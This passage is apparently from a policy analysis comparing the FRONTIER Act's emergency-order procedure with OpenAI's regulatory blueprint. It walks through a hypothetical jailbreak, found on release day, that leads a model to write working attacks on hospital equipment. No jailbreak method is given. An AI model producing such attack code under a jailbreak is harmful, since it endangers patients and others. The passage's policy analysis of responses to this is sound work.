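All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by President Trump. Members had not agreed on the core ideas by 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

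### A jailbreak on the day of release

Suppose a large American developer releases a model on a Monday morning, and that afternoon researchers at a competitor report a jailbreak that makes the model write working attacks on hospital equipment. The rest of the week would go very differently under the FRONTIER Act than under OpenAI's blueprint.

Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, officials would first have to decide whether the flaw was serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available. Officials would therefore have good reason to try the same requests on older models,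 a check that might have prevented the shutdown in June.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, provides two routes to an order. The developer's licensed outside auditor must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the danger is imminent. The secretary can also act alone, on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the flaw first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order must specify what would end it, and it can cover only certain users or uses. Congress must receive a copy within three days.

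Narrow orders are valuable because a full shutdown is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that a shutdown costs $50 million a day and officials need a week to check the report. The shutdown would then cost $350 million, which is worth paying to prevent $1 billion in damage only if that damage is more than 35 percent likely. If blocking attack code for unverified users prevented the same damage at a tenth of the cost, it would be worthwhile if the damage were more than 3.5 percent likely. A danger to patients' lives would justify acting at much lower odds.

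The bill's appeal process is slower. A developer that asked for a hearing on Tuesday could wait until day 31 for a decision, and the secretary may choose the hearing officer. The emergency order lasts at most 45 days, but the secretary can replace it with a 90-day final order, which the developer can challenge in court. Before the final order, a court can suspend the emergency order only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before any judge had considered whether the evidence justified it.

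Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would normally have already tested the model and its safeguards before Monday. If it had missed the jailbreak, it could study the report and recommend a repair, but the developer would decide whether to keep the model online. A careful developer might fix the filter within days without disrupting its customers, but a careless one could leave the model running and face legal liability only after someone had been hurt. Alarmed officials would probably turn to export controls again, since the blueprint gives them no emergency power.

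The FRONTIER Act would partly close that route by making its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not stop an official who cited another reason, such as foreign espionage. Even so, the Act handles this case better than the blueprint, because the government could act on the first day but would have to justify its action afterwards. Letting a judge review emergency orders within a week or two would remove the Act's worst flaw.
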